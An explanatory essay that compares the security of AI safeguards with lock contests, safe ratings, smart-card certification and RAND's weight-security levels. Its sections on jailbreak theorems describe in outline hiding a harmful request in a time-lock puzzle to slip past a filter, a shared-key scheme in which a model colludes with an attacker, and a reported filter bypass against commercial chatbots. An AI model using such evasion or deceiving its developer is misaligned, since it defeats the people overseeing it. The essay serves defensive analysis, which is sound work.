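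A single figure also does not show how much targets differ. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) describes an experiment in which the attacker slightly altered photographs of aeroplanes until a classifier took them for frogs. The easiest photograph needed about 10,000 queries, while the hardest withstood 256,000. Timm and colleagues found that leading chatbots differ widely too.

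Carlini made an exception for certified defences, which guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer for a given picture. Such guarantees are real, but Evans objected that limiting an attacker to small changes is unnatural. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot, for example, can type anything.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to prove that any finite set of guardrails, his word for safeguards, can be defeated by some prompt. Vassilev works at NIST, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026.

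Vassilev adapted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about numbers. He used a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. He assumed that a developer has a policy on which prompts to block, that prompts can be any length, and that a program called a checker verifies proofs of statements about the blocked prompts.

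For a large number n, such as a million, the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is false for only finitely many prompts. The policy blocks infinitely many, since adding harmless words to a blocked prompt makes another blocked prompt.

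A program could work through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020. If it printed a prompt, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed something that, according to the proof, no program under a million bits can print. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

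So far the argument follows Chaitin. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the argument does not show this. The statement the checker cannot verify is about how long a program must be to print the prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof.

A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap in Vassilev's proof. No prompt gets past it, yet nothing in the proof rules it out. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that also processes acceptable prompts, but he never uses that half of the definition in the proof. The conclusion would also not hold for a filter that accepts only twenty approved questions, and such a filter would have some use.

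Vassilev gave a second theorem for models that accept prompts only up to a maximum length, as real ones do. One branch of its proof is weaker still. The theorem was supposed to produce a true statement, but if short programs can print all the blocked prompts, the statement about length is false. Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem. Because the number of prompts is finite, a developer could in principle list every one and mark it as allowed or blocked. Vassilev replied that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. He is surely right, but that is an argument about limited resources rather than about what is possible in principle.

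Nobody seems to have published a reply to the argument. Its conclusion may still be true of any chatbot worth using, and Vassilev's informal case for it is more persuasive than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A finite set of rules will not settle every case.

Even a flawless proof of this kind would show only that a successful attack exists. Every message encrypted with a 128-bit key can be unlocked by some string, but nobody has enough computing power to find it. Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing the prompts. He draws an economic conclusion from it, saying in a NIST announcement that the goal is to reach a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommended that developers search constantly for new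 attacks, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

He thought that because AI models take their input in human language, this would be harder for them than for ordinary software, where finding an unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state.

### What a gatekeeper can and cannot check

The same family of theorems applies more soundly to programs than to prompts. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code which may run. The rule is that a program must never do one forbidden thing, such as opening a safe.

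Suppose the assistant submits a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so we don't know whether the program is safe. A gatekeeper that could judge every program of this type could also tell whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Pérez-Acle concludes that no rulebook whose verdicts a machine can check will admit all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

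The gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program if it also refuses some safe ones. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside its kernel, admitting only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a very crude rule of this sort accepts, using complete sets of toy machines. The rule admitted only machines that contained no forbidden action, even in parts they would never reach. It accepted 72 percent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47 percent of those with five. These percentages apply only to the toy machines and that one rule, but they illustrate the same tradeoff as when a chatbot refuses a harmless request.

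A time limit also removes the impossibility. If no program may run for more than a million steps, the gatekeeper can run each one up to that limit and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must use essentially the whole limit to check at least some programs.

Safety checks that use less computation work well until somebody writes a program to defeat them. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught every unsafe program that Pérez-Acle could classify. He then generated programs that predict a check's decision about them and do the opposite. At all eight time limits he tried, every check that used less than the full limit misclassified the program written against it. Testing a filter on a random sample of traffic may therefore tell a developer very little about how well it will stop an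 attacker.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers of chatbots face the same shortage of time, because every request has to pass through the filter and a slow filter would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine what an attacker can do with the difference in computing between the filter and the model. One of the team, Shafi Goldwasser, won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

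- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send prompts to the model, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings.
- The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, of which there are a great many.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and hides a message that can be read only after a set amount of computing, which adding more computers does not speed up. Cryptographers have candidates that they believe work, though the proofs depend on unproven assumptions, as they do for most ciphers.

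The attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle and cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it must let both through or block both. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answers the request. A filter could escape Vassilev's theorem by blocking everything, but that is ruled out here because the filter has to accept ordinary prompts.

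Unlike Vassilev, Ball and colleagues also show that making a disguised prompt takes about as long as making an ordinary one. The weakness of their result is that it proves only that there is a model for which no fast filter works, and they built that model to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey whatever is inside. They concede that the model may be contrived, but reply that attacks which once looked artificial to cryptographers have later caused real losses. In one such attack in 2016, a thief took more than $60 million in digital currency.

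Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claims more than the theorem proves, because the theorem does not cover every model. The article also reports some practical evidence: in 2025 a related team used a much simpler disguise to get forbidden answers past the filters of several commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini. This shows that those filters had the kind of gap the theorem describes, but not that developers could not afford to close it.

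The theorem gives a rough idea of what it would cost to close the gap. Suppose the model can spend 100 seconds on a prompt and the filter can spend one. A puzzle that takes 50 seconds to open gets past the filter. If the developer gives the filter 60 seconds, the attacker needs a puzzle that takes between 60 and 100. With 100 seconds, the filter can open anything the model can, and this attack fails. But then the filter costs about as much to run as the model, so each request costs about twice as much as without a filter. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a capable filter would still use the untrusted model, and how they would know that the filter itself was trustworthy.

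Extra computing does not help the filter in some of the cases the paper covers. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, they can use it as a one-time pad to hide a request that no filter, however fast, can recognise. The model would have to cooperate with the attacker, which would normally mean that somebody had tampered with it or that it had learned to deceive its developer. Another theorem, about filters that read the model's answers, holds even when the filter has more time than the model. It assumes that harm depends on something neither the filter nor the model can work out in time. Plain instructions for making a bomb do not fit that assumption, because a filter can recognise them.

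Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model rather than from filters around it. This follows for the models they constructed. But a company with an ordinary model can, besides using filters, train the model to refuse requests it finds inside puzzles, watch for customers who send strange prompts, and ban them. The theorems do not establish how much an attacker would have to pay to get past all of these defenses together.

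### Why no observation can show that a system is secure

Where proofs do not cover a system, experience cannot show that it is secure. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but a year without one could mean either that the system is secure or that nobody has found its flaw yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. Anyone who says that somebody will eventually guess it cannot be proved wrong, because they have not said when.

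The claim that a particular precaution is necessary also can't be refuted. Someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and no observation can show that a system is secure. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add precautions, but nothing that happens gives them a reason to drop one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account, which for 100 accounts would mean memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

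Herley's argument also applies to the view that security is a matter of degree. The claim that regular password changes improve security sounds more modest than the claim that they are necessary, but it is just as hard to refute, even if users who change their passwords suffer as many break-ins as everyone else. Its supporters can say that the precaution matters only when another defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. They can also say that the attack is too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

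The same asymmetry applies to the cost of breaking a system. An attacker who gets in for $5,000 has shown that breaking the system costs at most $5,000, but a hundred failed attempts do not show that it costs more than that.

A formal proof can supply the missing lower limit, but only under assumptions about the attacker. Herley distinguished between assumptions about what attackers cannot do and assumptions about what they can do. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But if the designer wrongly assumes that attackers can steal the file of stored passwords, nothing will ever reveal that the protection against that theft was unnecessary.

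*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares claims of security to scientific theories, which researchers keep until a counterexample turns up and then revise. This works only if a counterexample could refute the claim. Herley advises stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For instance, a developer could claim that ten paid experts with a budget of $50,000 will not find a universal jailbreak within a month, and finding one would refute the claim.

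## Timed attacks on locks and safes

For about sixty years, the London locksmiths Bramah & Co. kept a lock in their shop window in Piccadilly, beside a notice offering 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make a tool that opened it. The lock's reputation rested on very little testing, since *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of such challenges, records only one attempt before 1851, by a mechanic who failed after a week in 1817.

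### The London lock contest of 1851

In 1851 the British regarded two locks as unpickable, Bramah's and the "detector" lock that Chubb & Son had patented in 1818. Alfred Charles Hobbs, who came to London that year to represent an American lockmaker at the Great Exhibition, opened both. The Chubb lock was on the iron door of a vault in Westminster. According to *Chubb Detector Lock*, a short history of the product, Hobbs opened it in 25 minutes in front of eleven witnesses and relocked it without damage in another 7. Nobody from Chubb accepted the invitation to watch. The firm disputed the result and was still writing to the press about it in 1890.

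Hobbs took much longer to open Bramah's lock. The terms, which *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'* dates to 19 July, gave him 30 days and appointed three arbitrators. He worked in private and opened the lock after 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Bramah & Co. objected that no burglar would have the lock to himself throughout. Several commentators agreed that the lock was still safe for practical purposes. They had a good case, since a bank would rarely need to plan for an expert with that much time and privacy.

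The public reaction was mixed. *The Builder*, a trade weekly, thought Hobbs had both restored and destroyed confidence in locks. *The Times* worried that burglars would imitate him, and some journalists refused to print his methods. Lock makers benefited, because they brought out improved models and customers had a reason to replace locks they had thought would be secure for ever. Chubb's sales roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61, though the economy was growing too.

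Some makers still claimed their locks were perfect. In 1854 Hobbs failed to open a lock by Edwin Cotterill within a 24-hour limit, and Cotterill treated this as permanent proof of its security. Hobbs replied that every lock needed repeated public tests against the burglars of the day. The University of Leeds' *Security heritage making use of the past in the security sector* describes the same change across the industry, from promising "perfect security" before 1850 to continual improvement afterwards.

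Thieves took little interest in picking locks. George Price, a safe-maker, made many enquiries and could not find one case of a thief picking a good modern lock. Of the 36 safe-breakings he later examined, only two involved picking. The gang that stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 copied the keys. In 1865 burglars at a jeweller's in Cornhill, in the City of London, left the lock alone and forced the safe. Churchill argues that the contests were partly to blame, because their usual rules allowed attacks only on the lock, which encouraged makers to neglect the rest of the safe.

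### How laboratories rate safes

Laboratories now attack the whole safe and grade it by how well it resists. American makers follow Underwriters Laboratories' standard UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (current edition 2011). A TL-15 safe must resist common hand tools and portable electric tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. Two people attack the safe, according to *UL Rated Safes*, a guide from the manufacturer American Security Safes. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, a little smaller than a credit card, as Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes far longer than the rating, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store points out.

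UL (2009) lists classes up to TXTL-60X6, which is for safes that resist tools, torches and explosives for an hour. X6 means the testers may attack all six sides. In a plain TL-30 test, they attack only the door and front, so the rating does not measure how long the back would last.

The European standard, EN 1143-1, produces a score instead of a time. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the European text of 2012, gives the score for each attack as

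V = (t × c) + B,

where t is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool used, and B is the sum of the tools' basic values. A tool has a higher coefficient if its noise, smoke or fumes are likely to attract attention. Its basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use. The score therefore measures the burglar's preparation and risk of discovery as well as the time the job takes. One resistance unit is a minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0.

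In an invented example, testers have a quiet tool with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, and a loud one with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20. In the first test, they get into a safe after using the quiet tool for 3 minutes and the loud one for 9. The higher coefficient applies to all 12 minutes, so the score is V = 12 × 10 + 20 = 140. In the second test, they use only the quiet tool and need 25 minutes, so V = 25 × 5 = 125. The lower score counts. Grade III requires 120 units and grade IV requires 180, so the safe is grade III, provided it also scores at least 80 when the testers only have to make a hole about 12 centimetres across.

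The quiet attack scores lower although it takes twice as long. If guards arrived 15 minutes after the work began, they would catch burglars using only the quiet tool but miss those using the loud one. An owner who relies on guards therefore needs to know the shortest attack time from the grading tests as well as the grade.

The testers know much more than most burglars. They have the maker's drawings, which show the locks, bolts and any specially protected areas, and they may carry out trial attacks first. A team leader then chooses the tools and plan that seem likely to give the lowest score, and a timekeeper records each operation. No more than two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not pick the lock, because a separate standard covers locks. According to the safe standard, results depend on the team's skill, and real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer.

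Insurers use the grades to decide how much to cover. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says American insurers may require a TL-listed safe for some levels of cover. In Britain, each grade has a limit on the cash the owner may keep in the safe overnight, and Simply Safes, a retailer, puts the limit for valuables at ten times that. The *Insurance Approved Safes* catalogues from Safe Options and eSafes give the following amounts, which owners still have to confirm with their insurer.

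| Grade | Units needed for full entry | Overnight cash | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | £6,000 | Safe Options |
| I | 50 | £10,000 | Safe Options |
| III | 120 | £35,000 | Safe Options |
| IV | 180 | £60,000 | Safe Options |
| V | 270 | £100,000 | eSafes |

A grade V safe must have nine times the resistance score of a grade 0 safe, but insurers allow nearly seventeen times as much cash in it. If both safes are filled to the limit, a thief gets more cash per unit of resistance from the grade V safe.

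Insurers have not always trusted the certificates. Mike Palmer Consultancy's *How safe is a safe?*, a talk for British insurance surveyors from about 2011, describes a retest of two certified safes. The grade III safe was grade I at most, and the grade V safe was grade II at most. The testers had not been able to study the designs and expected a full test to produce even lower scores. Two safes are a small sample, and one of the bodies that requested the test represented established makers, who were losing sales to cheaper rivals. Insurers still acted on the result. Aviva told its surveyors to mark down safes certified by laboratories outside a recognised group, by two grades if the safe was grade II or above and by one if it was lower. Using the amounts in the table, this would cut the cash figure for a grade III safe from £35,000 to £10,000.

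Even an honest rating does not guarantee a minimum time. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that somebody may invent a better tool after the test. The rated time is not much use as an upper limit either, because burglars are unlikely to work in laboratory conditions. The American government rates some of its document containers at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more.

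A rating against force also does not cover an intruder who opens the lock without damage. The best American safe locks, called Group 1, should resist an expert for at least twenty hours. Most commercial safes in 2004 had Group 2 locks, which were thought secure only against non-experts. A skilled intruder could therefore open some formidable-looking safes without leaving a trace.

### Delay, detection and response

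A safe delays burglars until somebody comes to stop them. For this to work, the time they still need when the alarm goes off has to be longer than the time the guards take to arrive:

T − D > R,

where T is the time needed to break in, D is the time before detection and R is the response time.

Suppose the alarm goes off 2 minutes into the attack and the guards are 10 minutes away. They arrive at minute 12, so a safe that takes 15 minutes to break into is enough. If the alarm goes off at minute 6, the guards arrive at minute 16 and the same safe fails. The owner could buy a stronger safe, but a sensor that detected the burglars two minutes sooner would also solve the problem and might be much cheaper.

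Without an alarm, burglars who enter a shop on Saturday evening may have until Monday morning to open the safe, and no safe is rated to resist attack for that long. A better safe does little to make up for an unreliable alarm. If the alarm fails in one burglary out of ten, replacing a 15-minute safe with a 60-minute one will rarely prevent the loss in that burglary. EN 1143-1 therefore requires safes of grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable or provision for one.

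Secret documents need a different kind of protection, because a spy who copies them without leaving a trace does more harm than one who visibly breaks the cabinet. Blaze explains that the trade therefore classes attacks as forced if they leave obvious damage, covert if only an expert inspection would reveal them, and surreptitious if they leave no evidence at all. When a container holds secrets, discovering an attack promptly can be almost as important as preventing it, since an owner who knows that a code has leaked can change it.

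### What Blaze thought computer security could learn

Blaze admired how precisely the safe trade describes an attacker. A buyer can learn how long a safe should resist a given set of tools, then work out how quickly the guards have to answer the alarm. Blaze wrote that information security had nothing close to these measurements, for two reasons. Steel and other barrier materials have well-understood physical properties, and safes change slowly, while new computer systems and attacks replace old ones too quickly for anyone to learn much from hindsight. Electronic locks bring this problem to safes by adding software, and Blaze did not know how anyone would measure their security.

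Blaze also thought programmers could learn from the designers of safe locks, who know that factories cannot make perfect parts and so design locks that should still work with imperfect ones. He suggested designing systems that remain secure when some bugs are left, whereas much research on software security aims to remove every dangerous bug. He acknowledged that this advice has limits, because Group 2 locks turned out to tolerate imperfections less well than their designers expected.

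A typical combination lock has a dial with 100 marks and a three-number code, which suggests a million combinations. But the lock also opens for numbers close to the right ones, and manufacturers advise customers to avoid codes that do not look random. Blaze calculated that a lock with the widest permitted tolerance could have only 22,330 recommended codes, less than 2.5 percent of the apparent number. Password rules can similarly reduce the number of passwords people can choose from.

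The two fields disagree most about secrecy. Locksmiths were furious that Blaze had published his paper, but Schneier (2005) defended it in *Safecracking* and thought each field had much to learn from the other. Blaze complained that secrecy prevents buyers from judging a safe for themselves. The locksmiths' fear resembles one expressed in *The Times* in 1851, and the evidence from that episode is mildly reassuring. Two years after newspapers had described Hobbs's method, the *Wolverhampton Chronicle* reported knowing of no robbery in which anyone had picked a Chubb lock. The newspaper was local to Chubb and favoured it, but Price, who made rival products, had found much the same. But burglars then had easier ways in, so this does not show that publication is harmless when they have none.

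### Where the comparison with software and AI holds

A laboratory could grade an AI model much as it would a safe. It would have to state how many testers took part, how skilled they were, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards and what counted as success. Timm and colleagues' 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak defines success, as the six-square-inch hole does for a safe. The testers should also have the equivalent of the maker's drawings, so that they can adapt their attacks to the safeguards.

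Like a safe, a model can have several layers of protection, and the delays add up if breaking each layer takes separate work. The lock contests show the risk of testing only one layer. A developer who pays testers to look only for jailbreaks will not learn whether a thief could steal an employee's password and use it to switch off the filter.

The rule about response times also applies to a company that runs a model on its own servers. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak, monitoring flags the account after 5 hours of attempts, and staff take another 20 hours to ban it. The ban comes at hour 25, so the attack fails.

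But the attacker has lost only an account and keeps everything learned so far. If the safeguards have not changed, 15 more hours on a new account will complete the attack, 10 hours before the next ban. Some safes have the same weakness. Blaze noted that an intruder can spread work on the lock over several visits. The company therefore has to react faster, recognise the same person under a new name, or change the safeguards so that the earlier work is wasted.

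### Where it fails

Much of a safe's protection comes from burglars having to stand next to it. Blaze wrote that even the most sophisticated attacks on safes almost always carry some risk of exposure. The European formula accounts for that risk through the noise of the tools and the difficulty of carrying them. A person sending prompts from another country makes no noise, carries nothing and may be using a false name, so a failed attempt may cost no more than the prompt.

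Only a few people can work on a safe at once, but an attacker can send prompts to an AI system from a thousand accounts. If the work divides evenly, a search that would take one account 1,000 hours would take a thousand accounts one hour. Defenders would then have to respond in under an hour, although a sudden burst of similar prompts may be easier to detect.

Another difference is that a universal jailbreak works on every copy of a model at once, while someone who has learned to open one safe must spend the time and run the risk again at the next. Blaze estimated that opening a Group 2 lock without damage usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, and that a novice may need little more time than an expert, because the time depends mainly on the lock.

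The contrast is only partial. Robinson (2003), in *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack*, reported Blaze's discovery that a person with one lock and its key could work out the master key for a typical building. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also repair it for every customer at once, whereas a safe-maker who discovers a flaw has to repair or replace safes in thousands of buildings.

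A developer who releases a model for anyone to download gives up that advantage. Users can work on their own copies for as long as they like without being monitored or banned. They are in the same position as thieves who have carried a safe home. Owners of lighter safes try to prevent this by bolting them to the floor.

The loss also differs. Guards who catch burglars at the door recover the cash, and if the burglars escape, the insurer can replace it. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can't be made to forget it. Quick discovery still helps when the owner can make the information worthless, as a bank does by cancelling stolen card numbers, but nobody can cancel instructions for growing a pathogen. The defender has to stop the attacker before an AI model gives its first useful answer about such material, because a company that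 reviews conversations a day later can only prevent further answers.

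## Levels of protection defined by the attacker's resources

The attack-potential score of the Common Criteria, an international set of rules for certifying the security of products, is computing's closest equivalent to the rating on a safe. Laboratories use it for bank cards, electronic passports and other devices built around a secure chip. They look for the easiest successful attack on the device and assign points for everything that attack requires.

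### Scoring an attack on a smart card

The European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft revision from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory gives an attack points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the design it requires, the number of cards it uses up and the equipment it needs. It scores each factor twice, once for the person who discovers the attack and once for somebody else who repeats it from written instructions.

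In a hypothetical example, an expert with a €60,000 laser workstation spends three weeks working out how to extract the secret key from a bank card. A trained technician with the same equipment can then repeat the attack in five hours.

| Factor | Discovering the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 3 | Five hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Trained technician | 2 |
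| Knowledge of the design | Confidential documents for business customers | 2 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Cards used | 20 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Equipment | €60,000 workstation | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 9 |

The attack scores 23. A score of 16 to 20 counts as "basic", 21 to 24 as "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 as "moderate" and 31 or more as "high". If nobody finds an easier attack, the card resists attackers up to the enhanced-basic band. If the maker redesigned the chip so that both people needed a machine costing over €200,000, the score would rise by four points to 27, or moderate. If repeating the attack also took five weeks instead of five hours, the score would be 32, and the card could earn the top rating.

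The points rise much more slowly than the effort. Discovering an attack in a day adds one point for time, and taking more than a month adds five, so a card that scores 30 may be many times harder to break than one that scores 15.

Scoring the repetition separately accounts for attackers sharing methods. If the discoverer extracts a master key that every card contains, repeating the attack earns no points, because anyone with the key can use it. A published universal jailbreak would also score close to zero for repetition. The rules assume that the discoverer shares everything, although ENISA concedes that rival criminal gangs may not.

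An attack can also be too slow to matter. If the bank cancels a lost card within days, a thief who needs a week to extract its key gains nothing. But if the card holds a key that the whole payment system uses, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile.

These scores involve a good deal of judgement. Testing a new chip takes about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate how hard an attack would be to repeat instead of repeating it. The maker can challenge the estimate, and a certification body settles any disagreement. ENISA expects to revise the tables as computers get faster and tools get cheaper, and it already classes a high-end graphics card as standard equipment. Other schemes have adopted the same approach, including PSA Certified (2025), which certifies chips for connected devices and uses the same five factors.

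### Why stolen weights defeat other safeguards

A smart card protects a key of a few dozen characters, while an AI developer has to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, which can fill several terabytes. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can run it elsewhere, without the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the developer's computers. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

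*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, sets out how to prevent the theft of a model's weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with stolen weights pays only to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. At least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

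Nevo and his colleagues considered only theft and copying. A laboratory could therefore reach their highest security level and still offer customers a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by what they can spend on a single operation, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Class and level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
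| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit neatly in class 3, which also includes criminal syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but can already reach the systems that hold the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap.

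The budgets leave out what the attacker already has. A state agency in class 4 can intercept communications, operate under legal cover and use hacking tools it developed for earlier targets. RAND therefore warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state spends to carry out one more.

### How the levels work

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The experts scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the next two and 5 for the strongest. An armed break-in scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 2 for the fourth and 4 for the strongest. Defences against a method normally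 begin at the first level whose attackers score above 1, which is level 3 for bribery and level 4 for an armed break-in.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

- Level 1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, software updates and limits on who can open sensitive files.
- At level 2 the company keeps weights only on its servers, encrypts them whenever it moves them, tracks every copy and brings in outside reviewers.
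- Level 3 reduces the number of people with access and makes them work through software that is hard to copy weights from. An elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code.
- Level 4 relies on hardware for the most important protections, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. It also calls for confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it.
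- At level 5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers.

Level 3 also requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight.

The limit on outgoing data delays a thief, as the steel in a safe does. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out of the building can carry one megabyte a second. Copying everything would take about 23 days, and staff might notice in that time. The same connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

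### What the top level would cost

Level 4 already requires giving up more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At level 5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even one that had stopped all work at the laboratory. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others said this was unnecessary or impossible. The restriction would most affect researchers who study or modify a model, though RAND thought better interfaces could let many of them work without direct access.

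RAND (2024) wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". A company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet, and RAND did not think that products then on the market could defend a connected system against a determined, capable state. Several of the measures still had to be developed, including specialised hardware that would process customers' requests without exposing the weights. Some data centres would need a new design, which could take years. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

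The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some believed that the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that builds to level 5 accepts years of inconvenience, which would add no protection if the first group is right, and the weights could still be stolen if the second is.

### The 2026 draft standard for level 5

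Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed specification of the top level so far in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies and data centres. The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

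The draft avoids RAND's problem with customers by focusing on a different use. Its main example is a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and so earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a model can stay on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, each set of weights stays in an enclave inside a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

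The limit on data transfers makes training across several sites difficult. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange training updates this way once a day, but they concede that such training may prove infeasible. The draft also calls for entrances that admit people through a locked chamber, and for at least two people to be present during the most sensitive work.

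Several parts of the plan depend on things companies cannot yet buy. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to help keep their memory private, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with.

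RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about a narrower task. It describes a data centre that companies could build today, with proven technology, to run models. However, its limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency response and trials. This is some progress since 2024, but it does not give an ordinary developer a secure way to serve millions of customers.

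Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, an attacker could still steal the techniques used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five-level method to these techniques and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some model-building techniques are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A rival state that learns them must still pay to train its own model, but if it can afford that, it has less need to steal the weights.

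### What developers claim and who checks

Developers have mostly described the attackers they plan for or the security level they aim for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard directed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These are close to RAND's third class, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's level 3 covers insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels. It recommended about level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and about level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The public can learn from such a recommendation what security the company thinks a future model will need, but not how well it protects its current one.

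When the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* described the group's work, no company was at level 5, the top level. The document judged that current best practice fell short and that laboratories would probably automate AI research before reaching that level. The 2026 draft acknowledges OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief but says that this does not imply endorsement, so it commits neither company to anything.

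Outside checks on models are further advanced than checks on how companies store them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major American developer now lets a government centre, CAISI, evaluate models before release, and that the centre has completed more than 40 assessments. The evaluations are voluntary, and they do not show whether somebody could copy a model from the developer's servers.

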